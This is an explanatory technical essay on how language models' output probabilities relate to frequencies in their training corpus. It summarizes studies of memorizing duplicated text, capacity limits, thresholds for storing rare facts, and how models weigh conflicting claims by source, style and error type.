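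Sequences that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the models' output about 1,000 times as often as sequences that occurred once. All the models generated training sequences far less often than a model that had perfectly memorized the data would, and the shortfall was greatest for sequences that occurred once. Doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled the rate at which models generated these sequences, at every level of duplication.

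A modest difference at each token can produce a thousandfold difference over a whole passage. Suppose that 100 characters make up 25 tokens. If copying raises the probability of each token by a factor of 1.32, for example from 0.60 to 0.79, the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of 1.32²⁵, or about 1,000. A tenfold rise would require a factor of about 1.10 per token.

Ordinary smoothing would produce something similar to this effect, which Kandpal and colleagues call a novel phenomenon that deserves further study. Suppose that shorter contexts give each token of a passage a probability of 0.5. With an absolute discount of 0.75, a token in a passage that occurs once gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the passage occurs ten times, always with the same wording, the token gets 0.925 + 0.075 × 0.5 = 0.9625. The ratio is 1.54 per token, or almost 50,000 over 25 tokens. Kandpal and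 colleagues observed a much smaller effect, and networks don't use this formula, but the example shows that a method that heavily discounts single occurrences will generate duplicated passages disproportionately often.

The effect is largest for long passages, while the same difference per token would have little effect on a one-word answer. Copying therefore distorts the poll most when a model reproduces a slogan, a quotation or a boilerplate paragraph.

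### Copies inserted at random

Kandpal and colleagues used copies that were already in web text, and widely copied passages may differ from others in ways that make them easier to generate. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into a training corpus, choosing at random whether each would occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, along with control models without the insertions.

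One of their tests asks whether a model's loss reveals which passages were in its training data. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen passage that was left out, so 0.5 means no better than chance. These are the results for extracts of 1,000 characters from little-read books, in the corpus of 500 billion tokens:

| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
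|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion, control without insertions | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

A single copy was barely detectable even in the larger model, which scored 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the control that never had the passages. With 64 copies, detection was almost perfect, although at about 250 tokens each the copies together made up only one in 31 million tokens of the corpus. The smaller model needed more copies, which is consistent with its smaller capacity (see "What a model with limited capacity keeps and drops").

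With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model also memorized less on nearly every task when it trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. The literal target for an inserted passage is the same in both corpora, because the passage's first fifty tokens have only one continuation, with a frequency of 100%.

The order of the text also mattered. In a set of smaller models, Wei and colleagues inserted the copies during only one part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that received them throughout. The average loss over a corpus doesn't depend on the order of its documents, so the minimum of that loss can't explain this result. Rare text that appears early in training effectively counts for less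 in the finished model than its frequency in the corpus would imply. A common claim is less affected because it keeps recurring.

Wei and colleagues also replaced exact copies with paraphrases, which directly tests whether a network treats different wordings as the same question. For biographies, it did to a considerable extent. Given only a person's name, the larger model recovered details from heavily repeated biographies better after training on varied wordings than after training on identical copies. For multiple-choice exam questions, paraphrases didn't help, and the models did no better than chance on the original wording.

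## What a model with limited capacity keeps and drops

A network pools contexts partly because data on each one is scarce. It also has to pool them when it lacks the capacity to represent them separately, however much data the corpus holds. Maximum likelihood then determines which frequencies the network reproduces and which it drops.

### The nearest distribution a model can reach

Training can lower the average loss only by reducing Σ π(c) KL(c), the sum of the mismatches in each context, weighted by how often the context occurs. If no parameter setting brings every KL(c) to zero, the loss is lowest at the setting that minimizes this sum. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a projection because it is the closest to the corpus distribution that the model can express, as measured by KL divergence.

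Suppose that two contexts must share one prediction. The first occurs 900 times, and a certain answer follows it in 90% of cases. The second occurs 100 times, and the same answer follows it in 10% of cases. If the model gives the answer a probability of q after both, its average loss is

L(q) = −(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ln q − (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ln(1 − q) = −0.82 ln q − 0.18 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.82.

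| Shared probability | KL, common context | KL, rare context | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.758 | 0.176 |
| 0.82 | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |
| 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.10 | 1.758 | 0 | 1.582 |

The optimum, 0.82, is 8 percentage points below the common context's frequency and 72 above the rare one's. Someone who asks the question in the rarer wording gets the answer 82% of the time, although nine in ten of the writers who used that wording gave a different one. The 0.82 is the answer's corpus frequency across the two contexts combined (820 occurrences out of 1,000).

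### Why the probability spreads out

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction used in training penalizes a model much more for leaving out answers that occur in the corpus than for adding answers that don't. Suppose an answer occurs 1% of the time in the corpus and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. This raises the expected loss by 0.082 nats per prediction. Giving 1% to an answer that never occurs raises it by only 0.010. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that does occur approaches zero.

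A model that can't represent a distinction spreads its probability over both sides of it. Suppose that half the texts in a corpus continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles", and that a model has to predict the second word without using the first. Its loss is lowest when it gives a probability of one quarter each to "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York", so half of its output is names that never appear in the corpus. A model that always produced "New York" would write only real names, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to the texts that continue with "Los Angeles".

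Reversing the divergence, so that the average runs over the model's output instead of the corpus, reverses the ranking. Always producing "New York" now gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the blend gives an infinite one. Real networks can easily tell these two cities apart, but the same pressure applies to the distinctions they fail to represent.

### How many contexts the parameters can match

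Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, work out how many contexts a network can match if the frequencies may be anything at all. They define its capacity as the largest n such that, for any n different contexts and any next-token distribution after each, some parameter setting reproduces all n distributions. For a network with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens, they prove that

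n ≤ k / (ω − 1).

The proof works by counting degrees of freedom. A distribution over ω tokens has ω − 1 free numbers, because the last probability follows from the others, so n contexts require n(ω − 1) numbers. As the k parameters vary, the network's predictions form a surface of at most k dimensions. If k is smaller than n(ω − 1), that surface has zero volume in the n(ω − 1)-dimensional space that contains it, so the network can produce almost none of the possible combinations of frequencies.

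For a model with 405 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 8.1 million contexts. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has trillions of distinct contexts, since most long contexts occur only once. Madden and colleagues' bound is roughly twice as high when the distributions have to come from counts in a corpus, but that is still far below the trillions in the corpus. They also show that a one-layer transformer can reach a fixed fraction of the bound.

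This is a worst case, and text is far from it. A network that learns to put "Canberra" after any wording of the question about Australia's capital matches many contexts with a few parameters. The bound rules out a network that works as a lookup table for an entire corpus, but it doesn't show which frequencies a real network gets wrong.

### The output layer

The last layer imposes a narrower limit. It computes the logit of token v after context c as the dot product u(v) · h(c), so it produces tens of thousands of logits from a context vector h(c) that typically has a few thousand numbers.

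The target distribution can be written as a table of log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. The table's rank is the smallest number of its rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the model's context vectors have fewer dimensions than this rank minus one, its distribution must be wrong after at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are. With one dimension, for example, the log-ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's would always be a fixed multiple of the log-ratio of Canberra's to Melbourne's, so no context could raise one without changing the other.

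We can also work out what such a model preserves. Hold the token vectors fixed and let training adjust h(c) freely. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is q(v | c) − p(v | c), so the derivative with respect to h(c) is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by u(v). Setting it to zero gives

Σ_v q(v | c) u(v) = Σ_v p(v | c) u(v).

The model matches the average token vector in the corpus, which imposes a few thousand equations on tens of thousands of probabilities. If two tokens had identical vectors, the model would have to give them equal probabilities and could match only their combined probability in the corpus.

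How much this affects the answers people read is less clear. Godey and Artzi prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, for any vocabulary size. The errors can then fall on the less likely tokens, which matters for a poll because they include the minority answers.

Godey and Artzi argue that the larger problem is in training. The only feedback that reaches the lower layers is the weighted sum in the equation above, which loses 95–99% of the norm of the full gradient in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. To see the effect on learning, they trained eight models with 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion.

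They also built a toy language in which every text is a single token repeated. A transformer can express this language almost perfectly. But with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, their network failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried, although each token occurred about 300 times in the training data. A trained model can therefore fail to reproduce a frequency that its architecture could represent.

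### Bits per parameter

Several studies estimate capacity by measuring how much information a trained network has stored. Their figures range from less than one bit per parameter to nearly four, mainly because the studies measure different things.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies containing details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. The networks could retrieve these facts to answer questions, not just continue passages that contained them.

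In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The total information in such strings is known exactly, so the amount a model has stored is that total minus the number of bits needed to encode the strings with the model's help. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional precision was not used for storage.

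| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 100 exposures each | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The last figure comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used Morris and colleagues' general method on a different task with its own family of transformers. None of these numbers is universal, and Morris and colleagues measured theirs on models with at most 20 million parameters.

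Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store only about 1.5 trillion bits. Its loss on the Pile is roughly 2.2 bits per token. At that rate, reproducing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 32 trillion bits beyond what the model already predicts, more than 20 times what it could store.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity filled up. With still more text, the models stored less about particular passages and predicted new text better. The paper suggests that this may happen because a network with no space left to store passages separately has to share information between them. If so, limited capacity is part of the reason models generalize instead of reciting their training text.

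How much a network stores from one source also depends on the rest of the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the network stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. When they put a special token in front of every useful text, like a website's name at the top of a page, the twentyfold loss shrank to twofold, even though the facts and how often they occurred stayed the same.

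### Biographies in web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of real educational web pages and biographies of invented people. Each biography used five sentences to give a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. They shuffled the sentences and picked new templates for the wording each time a biography appeared in training. The models used the Pythia architecture and had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether its most likely continuation was exactly right.

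If recall followed the biographies' share of the corpus, doubling their mixture weight would roughly double it. These are the results for 70-million-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 people in the biographies:

| Mixture weight of the biographies | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

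Random guessing among the possible answers scores 0.44%, so models trained with a mixture weight below 25% had learned essentially nothing about individuals. In models with 410 million parameters trained on data about 1.28 million people, recall rose more abruptly, from the level of guessing at a mixture weight of 30% to 80% at a weight of 40%.

To test whether the models just needed more training, Gu and colleagues continued training a 70-million-parameter model at a weight of 20% until it had processed 512 billion tokens and been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Recall stayed near zero. They also measured how much training different weights require to reach a given level of recall. At high weights, halving the weight about doubled the training needed, but below 40% the requirement grew at least exponentially as the weight fell.

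The model was large enough to store the facts. Five random attributes amount to about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits for everyone, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a network with 70 million parameters can store about 140 million bits. At a mixture weight of 80%, the same kind of network recalled 87% of the facts. At 20%, it had the same capacity but used it for web text.

Removing training data could even increase recall. When biographies of all 1.28 million people made up 20% of the training data, a 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of the facts. Gu and colleagues then dropped 44% of the people but kept the biographies' share at 20%, so each remaining biography appeared more often. Recall, still measured over all 1.28 million people, rose to 39.8%. When they dropped only 37.5% of the people, recall was 1.2%.

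They also found a threshold in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though to save computing time they used biographies of only 20,000 and 10,000 people, respectively, and at most 2 billion training tokens. A similar jump occurred when they replaced the biographies with mathematical text that included exercises on calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to names and dates.

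### Why recall jumps

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by treating training as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the goods worth most per unit of space. The bag's size is the network's capacity in bits, and a bit's value is how much storing it lowers the loss.

If a person's birth city is equally likely to be any of 200, a model that doesn't know it has a loss of log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, whenever the city comes up, and a model that has stored it has none. If the city comes up at a fraction f of positions in the corpus, storing it takes 7.6 bits of capacity and lowers the average loss by 7.6f bits. Each bit of capacity therefore lowers the average loss by f bits, which depends on how often the fact comes up but not on how many bits it takes to store.

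Bits spent on web text have diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns, such as grammar and common phrases, come first. The loss of language models on such text falls roughly as a power of their size. If a capacity of M bits brings the web loss to C + A M^(−α), one more bit lowers it by

α A M^(−α−1).

A model that minimizes its loss will spend everything on web text until the value of another bit there drops below f. (With a large share of biographies, the web term also needs a factor of 1 − r, where r is their mixture weight.) Setting the two values equal gives the threshold frequency:

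f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

All the invented people occur equally often, so a bit of capacity used on any of them has the same value. As the mixture weight rises, they all become worth storing at the same threshold. Below that threshold, further training doesn't help because it leaves f unchanged. It increases the total number of exposures, but also the amount of web text competing for the same capacity.

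This explanation assumes that training finds the best use of the model's capacity, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, so Gu and colleagues tested its main prediction. They divided 10,000 people into 100 groups of widely varying frequency and found the frequency at which each model's recall dropped below 80%. This threshold fell with model size M as M^(−1.152). They had estimated α at 0.283 from how web loss fell with model size, which predicts an exponent of −1.283, reasonably close to the measured value for such a simple theory.

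Allen-Zhu and Li found that 1,000 exposures almost made up for the junk, which can be consistent with Gu and colleagues' result because the competing text was different. Allen-Zhu and Li's setting was fully synthetic, whereas Gu and colleagues' filler was real web text, which always has more patterns to learn. In the knapsack account, the value of the competing text matters as much as its quantity.

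### What a model answers when it hasn't stored the fact

Below the threshold, Gu and colleagues' models still gave answers. A 410-million-parameter model trained without any biographies scored zero on every attribute. Models of the same size trained with a biography mixture weight of 10% to 30% scored close to the rate for random guessing, which was about 1% for the 100 possible majors and 0.5% for the 200 possible cities. These models had evidently learned which majors and cities occur in biographies, but not which ones belonged to which person.

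Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed the same thing during training. Their network quickly learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its loss then plateaued at the entropy of that distribution, the lowest loss possible without information about individuals. It began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

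So the counts behind a model's answer may come from a different question than the poll claim assumes. Suppose the five pages mentioning an obscure chess player all say she was born in Bergen, so the corpus frequency of Bergen after her name is 100%. A model that hasn't stored the fact will name birthplaces about as often as they occur for chess players in general, so it might well say Moscow, even though nobody has written that she was born there. As with the shared probability of 0.82, the model applies the frequencies of more common, similar contexts to the rarer one.

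The fallback isn't always well calibrated. Zucchet and colleagues found that once a network starts to learn about individuals, it also becomes overconfident about people who weren't in its training data. It might then give the chess player one wrong birthplace with high probability, rather than a spread of plausible ones.

Rare material can thus be missing from a model's answers altogether, then appear almost in full after a modest increase in its share of the corpus. This probably affects obscure facts more than minority opinions. A model has to store a random birth city separately for each person, but a view held by 2% of writers on a popular subject comes up often and takes few bits to record, so it should be well above the threshold. Gu and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this, since each of their facts has only one answer (see "When the corpus contradicts itself").

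### Larger models

Larger models should store rarer facts. With the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, ten times the capacity lowers the threshold frequency for storing a fact by a factor of about 14. They tested this by asking the published base models of the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families about subjects of varying popularity. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views because they couldn't count the facts in the training data. In each family, the popularity a subject needed before the model answered reliably fell roughly as a power law in model size, but the rate differed between families.

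Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose about linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly on tests of reasoning. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one actual work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

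This smooth rise is compatible with sharp thresholds because a real corpus has facts of every frequency, so a growing model crosses many thresholds one after another. In Li's account, accuracy on each tier follows an S-shaped curve, and the average of seven such curves is close to a straight line. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise treats recall as depending jointly on a model's size and a topic's frequency.

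For single facts in natural text, frequency is a less reliable guide to what a model keeps. *LMEnt* (2025) compared the facts that a model with 1 billion parameters knew at successive checkpoints in training. From one checkpoint to the next, the model learned 8% of the unknown facts that had appeared one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times. Gu and colleagues expect the effect of frequency to be blurred in this way because real facts differ in how hard they are to learn. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found the same phases of learning in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters as in its controlled experiments, which is some evidence that effects of data composition persist in larger models.

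Thresholds that depend on model size also complicate the choice of training data. Ettinger and colleagues used models with 30 million parameters to help choose the data mix for Olmo 3. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may learn nothing from a source that a large one would learn well, in which case the small model's results give no reason to include that source.

Developers of closed frontier models publish neither parameter counts nor mixture weights, so outsiders can't calculate which facts fall below the threshold. A model's size can be estimated from what it knows, but only roughly. Li's estimates have a margin of about a factor of three in either direction. Gu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Nobody has published a controlled test of the threshold near that scale.

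## When the corpus contradicts itself

Questions with conflicting answers in the corpus can show how a model divides its probability between those answers, whereas a fact with only one answer shows just whether the model has stored it. Suppose half of the texts that answer a question give one answer and half give another. Frequency matching predicts a 50/50 split. A second prediction is that the model will favour an answer that follows from a learnable rule over one that it has to memorize case by case. This would often favour the correct answer, because correct answers to different questions tend to follow the same rules, while mistakes need not follow any rule. A third prediction is that the model will favour the answer that appears in better-written text or comes from a source that has been right elsewhere.

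A model can also seem to favour an answer when it doesn't. If it gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, a user who always takes the more probable one will get the first answer every time. This sharpens the corpus frequencies rather than departing from them, and some of the best-known results are examples of it.

### Two biographies of one person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) ran a simple version of the test. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people, and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They continued training four published models on these texts for 20 or 40 passes. The table gives the average probabilities of the two answers, and the probability of the first answer in a model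 trained without the contradicting biographies.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | First answer, no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Averaged over a thousand people, the two answers received almost equal probability, as frequency matching predicts, although 15% to 31% went to other tokens. But a model that picked one answer at random for each person and gave it all the probability would also have even averages. For individual people, GPT-2 XL's probabilities for the two answers differed by an average of about 0.27, which corresponds to roughly 0.56 for one and 0.29 for the other, or about two to one. With two other wordings of the prompt, the difference was about 0.36. So the model matched the frequencies across people but typically favoured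 one answer for any given person.

Pham and colleagues don't explain these leanings. They updated the models on one biography at a time, so it may matter which of the two came last. The wording of the prompt certainly matters. Across five phrasings, each of the two answers was GPT-2 XL's top choice at least once for 49% of the people. For the other models, the figure was 65% to 69%.

The models retained both biographies. When Pham and colleagues amplified the 30 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the losing answer, that answer won in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

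The university names are random letters and both biographies have the same style, so no rule or sign of quality could favour either answer. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds when frequency is almost the only difference between the two answers in its training data.

### Correct and incorrect solutions

Mathematics is different, because the right answers follow rules. In Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, small transformers learned from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem occurred exactly twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. There were two kinds of incorrect solution:

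- **Random errors.** One step contains a plausible miscalculation, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, and different problems have unrelated errors.
- **A consistent false rule.** Every problem of a type has the same kind of error. For instance, the solutions always expand a(b + c) as ab + c.

To measure whether a model favours the truth, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, an average of 12 for random errors, and computed

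share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ)].

A model that matches the corpus frequencies has a share of exactly 50%. The measures in the last two columns of the table below use only one wrong solution for each problem.

| Parameters | Consistent false rule: share | Random errors: share | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
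| 3.5 million | 43.5% | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 45.8% | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 46.4% | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 48.8% | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% |

The 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution a probability nine percentage points higher than its share of the corpus. This departs from frequency matching because the difference is in the probabilities themselves and doesn't come from choosing the most probable answer. Pooling similar problems wouldn't produce it either, because half of their solutions are also wrong.

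The smaller models showed no such preference. Part of their shortfall is an artefact of assigning some probability to strings that never occur in the corpus. On a related corpus with no errors, where the share should be 100%, it was 99.7% for the largest model and 64.1% for the smallest. This effect could therefore hide a slight preference for the truth in the small models. On a second corpus, where each problem came with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million.

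The correct solution had no advantage over the consistent false rule at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

When the false rule was more common than the correct one, frequency determined which solution had the higher probability. In a test with the smallest model, the false solution had the higher probability in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Krestnikov also swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and mixed the altered paragraphs with an equal number of originals. The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs.

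With random errors, the preference for the truth survived being outnumbered. When each problem had four different wrong solutions and one right one, the correct solution's share was 36% instead of the 20% that frequency matching predicts. (Restricting the comparison to solutions of equal length lowers this to 31%.)

A popular misconception resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because many people repeat it in the same form. If these results carry over to ordinary text, training would modestly reduce random errors, but the model would reproduce popular misconceptions about as often as they appear in the corpus.

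### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. This comparison gives pair accuracy, the percentage of problems for which the correct solution has a higher probability per token than the wrong one. The largest model's pair accuracy was 87.4%, which seems to show a strong preference for the truth.

Suppose a model has learned that half of the solutions in its corpus are wrong, but can't tell which of 12 possible errors a wrong solution to a given problem will contain. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The correct solution is then twelve times as probable as any single wrong one, although the model has only reproduced the proportions of right and wrong in its corpus. Together, the wrong solutions are as probable as the correct one.

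At 86 million parameters, the full sum puts the correct solution 9 points above 50%. The excess is 27.6 points if the correct solution is compared only with the wrong solution that occurs in the corpus, and 37.4 points if pair accuracy is used, so these two measures exaggerate the effect about threefold and fourfold. For the smaller models, they show a preference where the full sum shows none.

### The compression explanation

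Krestnikov designed these experiments around the idea that a network might learn correct solutions more readily than errors because they take fewer bits to encode. Minimizing cross-entropy also minimizes the number of bits needed to encode the corpus using the model. One compact set of mathematical rules covers all the correct solutions, whereas every random error needs bits of its own. The same reasoning explains why training doesn't penalize a consistent false rule, which is about as compact as the true one.

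Krestnikov ran two experiments to test this, and both count against his original reading of them. The first gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Random picks take extra bits to encode, so adding rules should have favored the correct solution. In the smallest model, pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, but the correct solution's share went from 47.9% to 47.8% to 38.7%. Pair accuracy rose because the false solutions' share was split among more rules. An earlier version of the paper used this rise as the main evidence for the compression account, an argument Krestnikov now withdraws.

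The second experiment used a single false rule for multiplication and varied how much a network would have to store to learn it. The rule adds an offset to the correct product, taken from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If the cost of storage mattered, the truth should have done better against longer tables. These are the shares at 86 million parameters:

| Numbers in the table | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
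|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share against the one wrong solution in the corpus | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Share against all the wrong solutions the table allows | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The first row rises as predicted, but only because a model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the entries. The second row doesn't rise. Krestnikov keeps compression as a motivation for the work and says the experiments don't measure it.

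The second experiment also showed that consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule keeps its share of the probability. A table with one number is a consistent false rule, but it was an exception to the main result: the correct solution had more than half the probability at every model size. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the other steps correct, though it isn't known whether that explains the exception.

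### Errors that a model can predict

Another experiment kept each problem's list of about 17 or 18 possible wrong solutions fixed and varied the method of choosing among them. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a rule that a network can learn. In others, the choice depended on several numbers or was random. For this experiment, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems.

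| How the corpus chose the wrong solution | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem (no model learned this) | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| From two or three last digits (two smallest sizes only) | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| From one last digit | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| One consistent false rule (compared only with its own error) | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| No wrong solutions in the corpus | 96.4% to 99.0% |

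The correct solution was about five points above its corpus frequency when the errors were unpredictable, and about seven points below it when one digit predicted them. This pattern held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, though the larger sizes had only two training runs per condition. It suggests that predictability matters more than the amount a network has to store.

At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the error that the digit selected, so the results don't show that the models came to prefer the false system. The correct solution's overall share fell below 50% because other wrong solutions also received probability. The models may have been less sure how to do the arithmetic, and Krestnikov can't rule this out, because the evaluation saved only ratios of probabilities and he had deleted the models. A learnable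 error can be stored more compactly than a random one, so the compression account remains possible but unproven.

The preference for the truth may also depend on the architecture. The models in the table use the Qwen3 architecture. A model about the size of the smallest of them, but with the older GPT-2 architecture, gave the correct solution 51.2%, too close to 50% to tell whether it shares the preference. All these models are far smaller than current frontier models and were trained only on formal mathematics.

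### Newspapers and novels

Random errors and consistent rules differ in content. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether writing style matters when the content of conflicting claims favours neither. They gave each of 1,000 invented people two conflicting sets of facts and wrote five texts for each set. One set might be written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel ("Once upon a time…"). They trained Llama 2 7B on all the texts for five passes, then compared the probabilities the model gave to short, plain statements of the facts in each set.

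The newspaper's version had the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of comparisons with social media. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even, at 50.3%. Correctly spelled text was more probable than misspelled text in 59.5% of comparisons. The newspaper's advantage over novels was just as large when the test statements were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the prompt. In a series of Pythia models, the advantage of newspapers over social media grew with model size.

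Each side has only one version of a fact here, so vote splitting can't explain the result. The model favored one side even though both had the same number of texts, so its probabilities departed from the corpus frequencies. The size of the departure is uncertain because the score counts how often one version wins, not by how much. A win rate of 64% is compatible with probabilities very close to 50/50. The model also learned facts from newspaper-style text faster, so some of the advantage might disappear with longer training.

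To find out where the preference comes from, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers and opened each biography with a phrase such as "According to" followed by a newspaper's name. For some people, additional texts with no named source supported group A nine times as often as group B. For other people, the two groups contradicted each other one to one, with no further evidence. The model favoured group A for this second set of people too. When the additional texts supported both groups equally, the preference stayed near 50%. It also stayed near 50% when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

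Similarly, they erased the preference for newspapers over novels by adding texts that supported both equally, and reversed it by adding texts that mostly supported the novels. Formal style therefore has no fixed advantage. It helps a claim because formal texts have tended to agree with the rest of the corpus. On a single disputed fact, the model doesn't simply follow the number of texts on each side, but the weight it gives each text still depends on frequencies elsewhere in the corpus. A style or source that usually agrees with the majority on other facts gets more weight even when the disputed fact has no majority, whether or not the majority is right on those other facts.

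### Sources with a record

A related experiment separated learning a source's track record from learning new claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. Their training texts included definitions, such as one linking the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, and questions and answers about the aliases, such as one saying that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers, and those with the second contradicted them.

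In a second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but on no questions about them. When they asked the model about the new aliases, its answers agreed more with the definitions that had the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size, first becoming noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The loss on the two kinds of definition was almost identical, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well but applied the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

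This is another departure from counting every occurrence equally, though only in new contexts, where the corpus frequencies leave the answer open.

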